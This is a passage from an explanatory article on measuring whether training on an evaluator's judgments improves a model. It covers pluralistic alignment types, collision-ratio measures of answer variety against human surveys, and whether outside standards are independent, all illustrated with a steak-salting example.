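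Agreement between the copies doesn't show that they improved. They agree before training starts, and may still agree later because both kept an error from the base model. The test also can't detect a mistake that both evaluators share. Two copies can drift apart by chance, so developers would need several pairs, plus a pair trained on randomly chosen answers to show how large a gap chance produces.

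Wei and Zhang came close to this design when they trained the same image generator on honest and on sabotaged comparisons. Dierking and colleagues came closer, because each of their copies ended up giving answers on the side it was trained toward, even when the base model's answers had favored the other side. But the questions in this second study had no right answers, so we can't tell from the result whether the training made the models better or worse.

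### Questions with no agreed answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if people can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if it has some evidence behind it, or the support of a substantial part of the population, but isn't settled.

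They then define three ways in which a model can represent many reasonable answers:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting all of them. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism** means faithfully taking up whichever perspective a user specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as some chosen population would.

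Suppose 60% of cooks salt a steak just before cooking and 40% salt it the night before. Three imaginary models show that these properties can occur separately.

| Model's behavior | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains both methods every time, even when told to argue for one | yes | no | no |
| Recommends "just before" by default but argues for either when told to | no | yes | no |
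| Recommends "just before" in 60% of answers and "the night before" in 40%, whatever the instruction | no | no | yes |

If training turned the third model into the first, each reader would learn about both methods, but the model would be worse at predicting what cooks would say in a survey. Which property training should preserve depends on how the model will be used. Sorensen and colleagues suggest Overton pluralism for advice, steerability for customized assistants, and distributional pluralism for simulating a population.

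A model that presents every side can make a fringe view seem as well supported as the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest countering this by stating how much support each answer has. A steerable model may reduce a group's perspective to a stereotype. A model that matches a population's distribution of opinions will repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are.

Reinforcement learning can increase pluralism if the reward favors it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rewarded responses for covering the views on a reference list and keeping them distinct. A classifier scored how well a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses expressed the listed views. The average score was 17 before training, 27 when the prompt explicitly requested many views, and 47 after training. The list began as machine-written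 views that people later reviewed, so the model learned to cover the views that came through this process. The score doesn't measure whether the model could argue for one view on request.

### Comparing variety with a target

A fall in variety is a loss only if the model had the right amount to begin with. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, therefore compare models with people. Their measure is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

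collision probability = sum of the squared probabilities of all answers

collision ratio = model's collision probability / people's collision probability

A ratio above 1 means the model is more uniform than people, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied. The steak example shows what the ratio can and can't detect.

| Who answers | Just before | The night before | "Use sugar instead" | Collision probability | Ratio |
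|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.52 | – |
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Model 3 | 45% | 30% | 25% | 0.36 | 0.68 |

Model 2 has a perfect ratio even though it reverses the majority and minority views. Model 3 is more varied than the cooks only because it makes a mistake they don't make.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models on three large opinion surveys, telling each model which demographic group to represent. Three were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, where they compared program structure instead of looking for exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than human programmers, and both Gemma models were less varied.

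In the programming comparison, the human programs had all been accepted as correct solutions, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. So some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been errors, like the sugar in the example.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model's median ratio came within 10% of 1. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1, and one model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 before it recovered. The researchers also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that closely matches people's answers must also match their variety. But a model can match the variety without matching the answers, as Model 2 does. This training used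 one round of human answers and no evaluator, so it provides little evidence about repeated training on only approved outputs.

Matching people's answers isn't always the right goal either. In Jain and colleagues' classification, a request to roll an imaginary die should produce six equally likely results. A factual question should get one answer, and matching a survey that found people divided would add errors. Adding randomness also isn't the same as adding perspectives. Jo brought a small Llama model's opinions closer to survey results, cutting the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17, just by changing the sampling temperature, which can't alter which answer the model ranks first.

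### Is every outside standard another evaluator?

A skeptic can say that no test separates truth from an evaluator's beliefs, because someone wrote the answer key, designed the survey and decided which population to match. On this view, each test only compares one evaluator with another that the researcher trusts more. Bajaj makes this worry precise by distinguishing failures that an additional measurement would catch from failures that no available measurement can catch. If the editor, the answer key and the researcher all share a mistake, none of the tests described above will detect it.

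No standard is infallible, but checking one against another can still help if they tend to make different errors. Suppose two sources each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions, and only about 1.2% of those shared answers are wrong. If they always make the same errors, they agree on everything and are still wrong 10% of the time. The value of a second standard therefore depends on how differently it arrives at its answers. Judge models from several companies may add little, as the school math experiment showed.

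A kitchen scale can test the editor's belief that searing seals in the juices. If it does, a seared steak should lose less weight in cooking than an unseared one. The scale can be badly calibrated, but its readings don't depend on what the editor believes about searing. Bajaj describes a similar check in software. A widely used reinforcement learning library had a mistake in one line of its GRPO code, yet training scores looked healthy throughout. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with the method's published specification, which had not been used to produce any of the training scores.

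A standard stays independent only while it has no influence on training. If developers train 20 versions of a model and release the one that scores best on the answer key, the key has become part of the evaluator, and they need a new standard to judge that version.

The reply is much weaker for questions of value, because no measurement can settle whether a trip needs a plan. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general-purpose assistant should match and offer no single answer. Researchers can still measure whether a model moved toward the views of a specified population, or lost a view that some people in it hold, but choosing the population is also a value judgment.
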